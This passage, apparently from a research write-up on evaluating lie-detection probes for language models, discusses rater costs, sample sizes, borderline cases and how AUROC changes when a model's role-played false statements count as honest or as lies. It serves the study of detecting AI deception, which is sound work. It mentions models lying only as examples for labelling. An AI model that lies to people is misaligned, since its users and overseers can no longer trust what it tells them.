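If rating a conversation takes a minute, five ratings for each of 1,000 conversations take 83 hours. Rating only 400, with extra borderline cases, takes 33 hours. Using far fewer would make the results less precise. With 100 borderline cases, the share that the probe flags has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, and narrowing that to 5 points takes almost 400 cases. Raters for specialised topics cost more because they need relevant knowledge, for example some medical knowledge to grade the stakes of a question about drug doses.

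Researchers who can't afford raters can still do much of this evaluation if a judge has already rated every example. They can publish the counts, run the probe on the discarded examples and plot its scores against the judge's. The judge's mistakes will affect the plot, but readers will see whether the probe's scores rise steadily, jump or stay flat across the middle of the judge's range.

Including borderline cases will usually lower the headline AUROC, which puts researchers at a disadvantage if their competitors report only clear cases. They can publish A(clear, clear) next to the full AUROC so that readers can still compare the probe with earlier ones.

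Some labels will stay undetermined however much time raters spend on them. For example, whether a model that plays a flat-earther is lying depends on the definition of a lie. Researchers can calculate the result under each definition. Suppose a probe scores 50 undisputed lies above 50 honest answers, and its scores for 20 role-play answers are evenly mixed with those for the honest answers. If role-play counts as honest, the AUROC is 1. If it counts as lying, the probe separates those 20 answers from the honest ones no better than chance, and the AUROC falls to (50 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 70 = 0.86. A paper could report both values and let the detector's users choose the definition.
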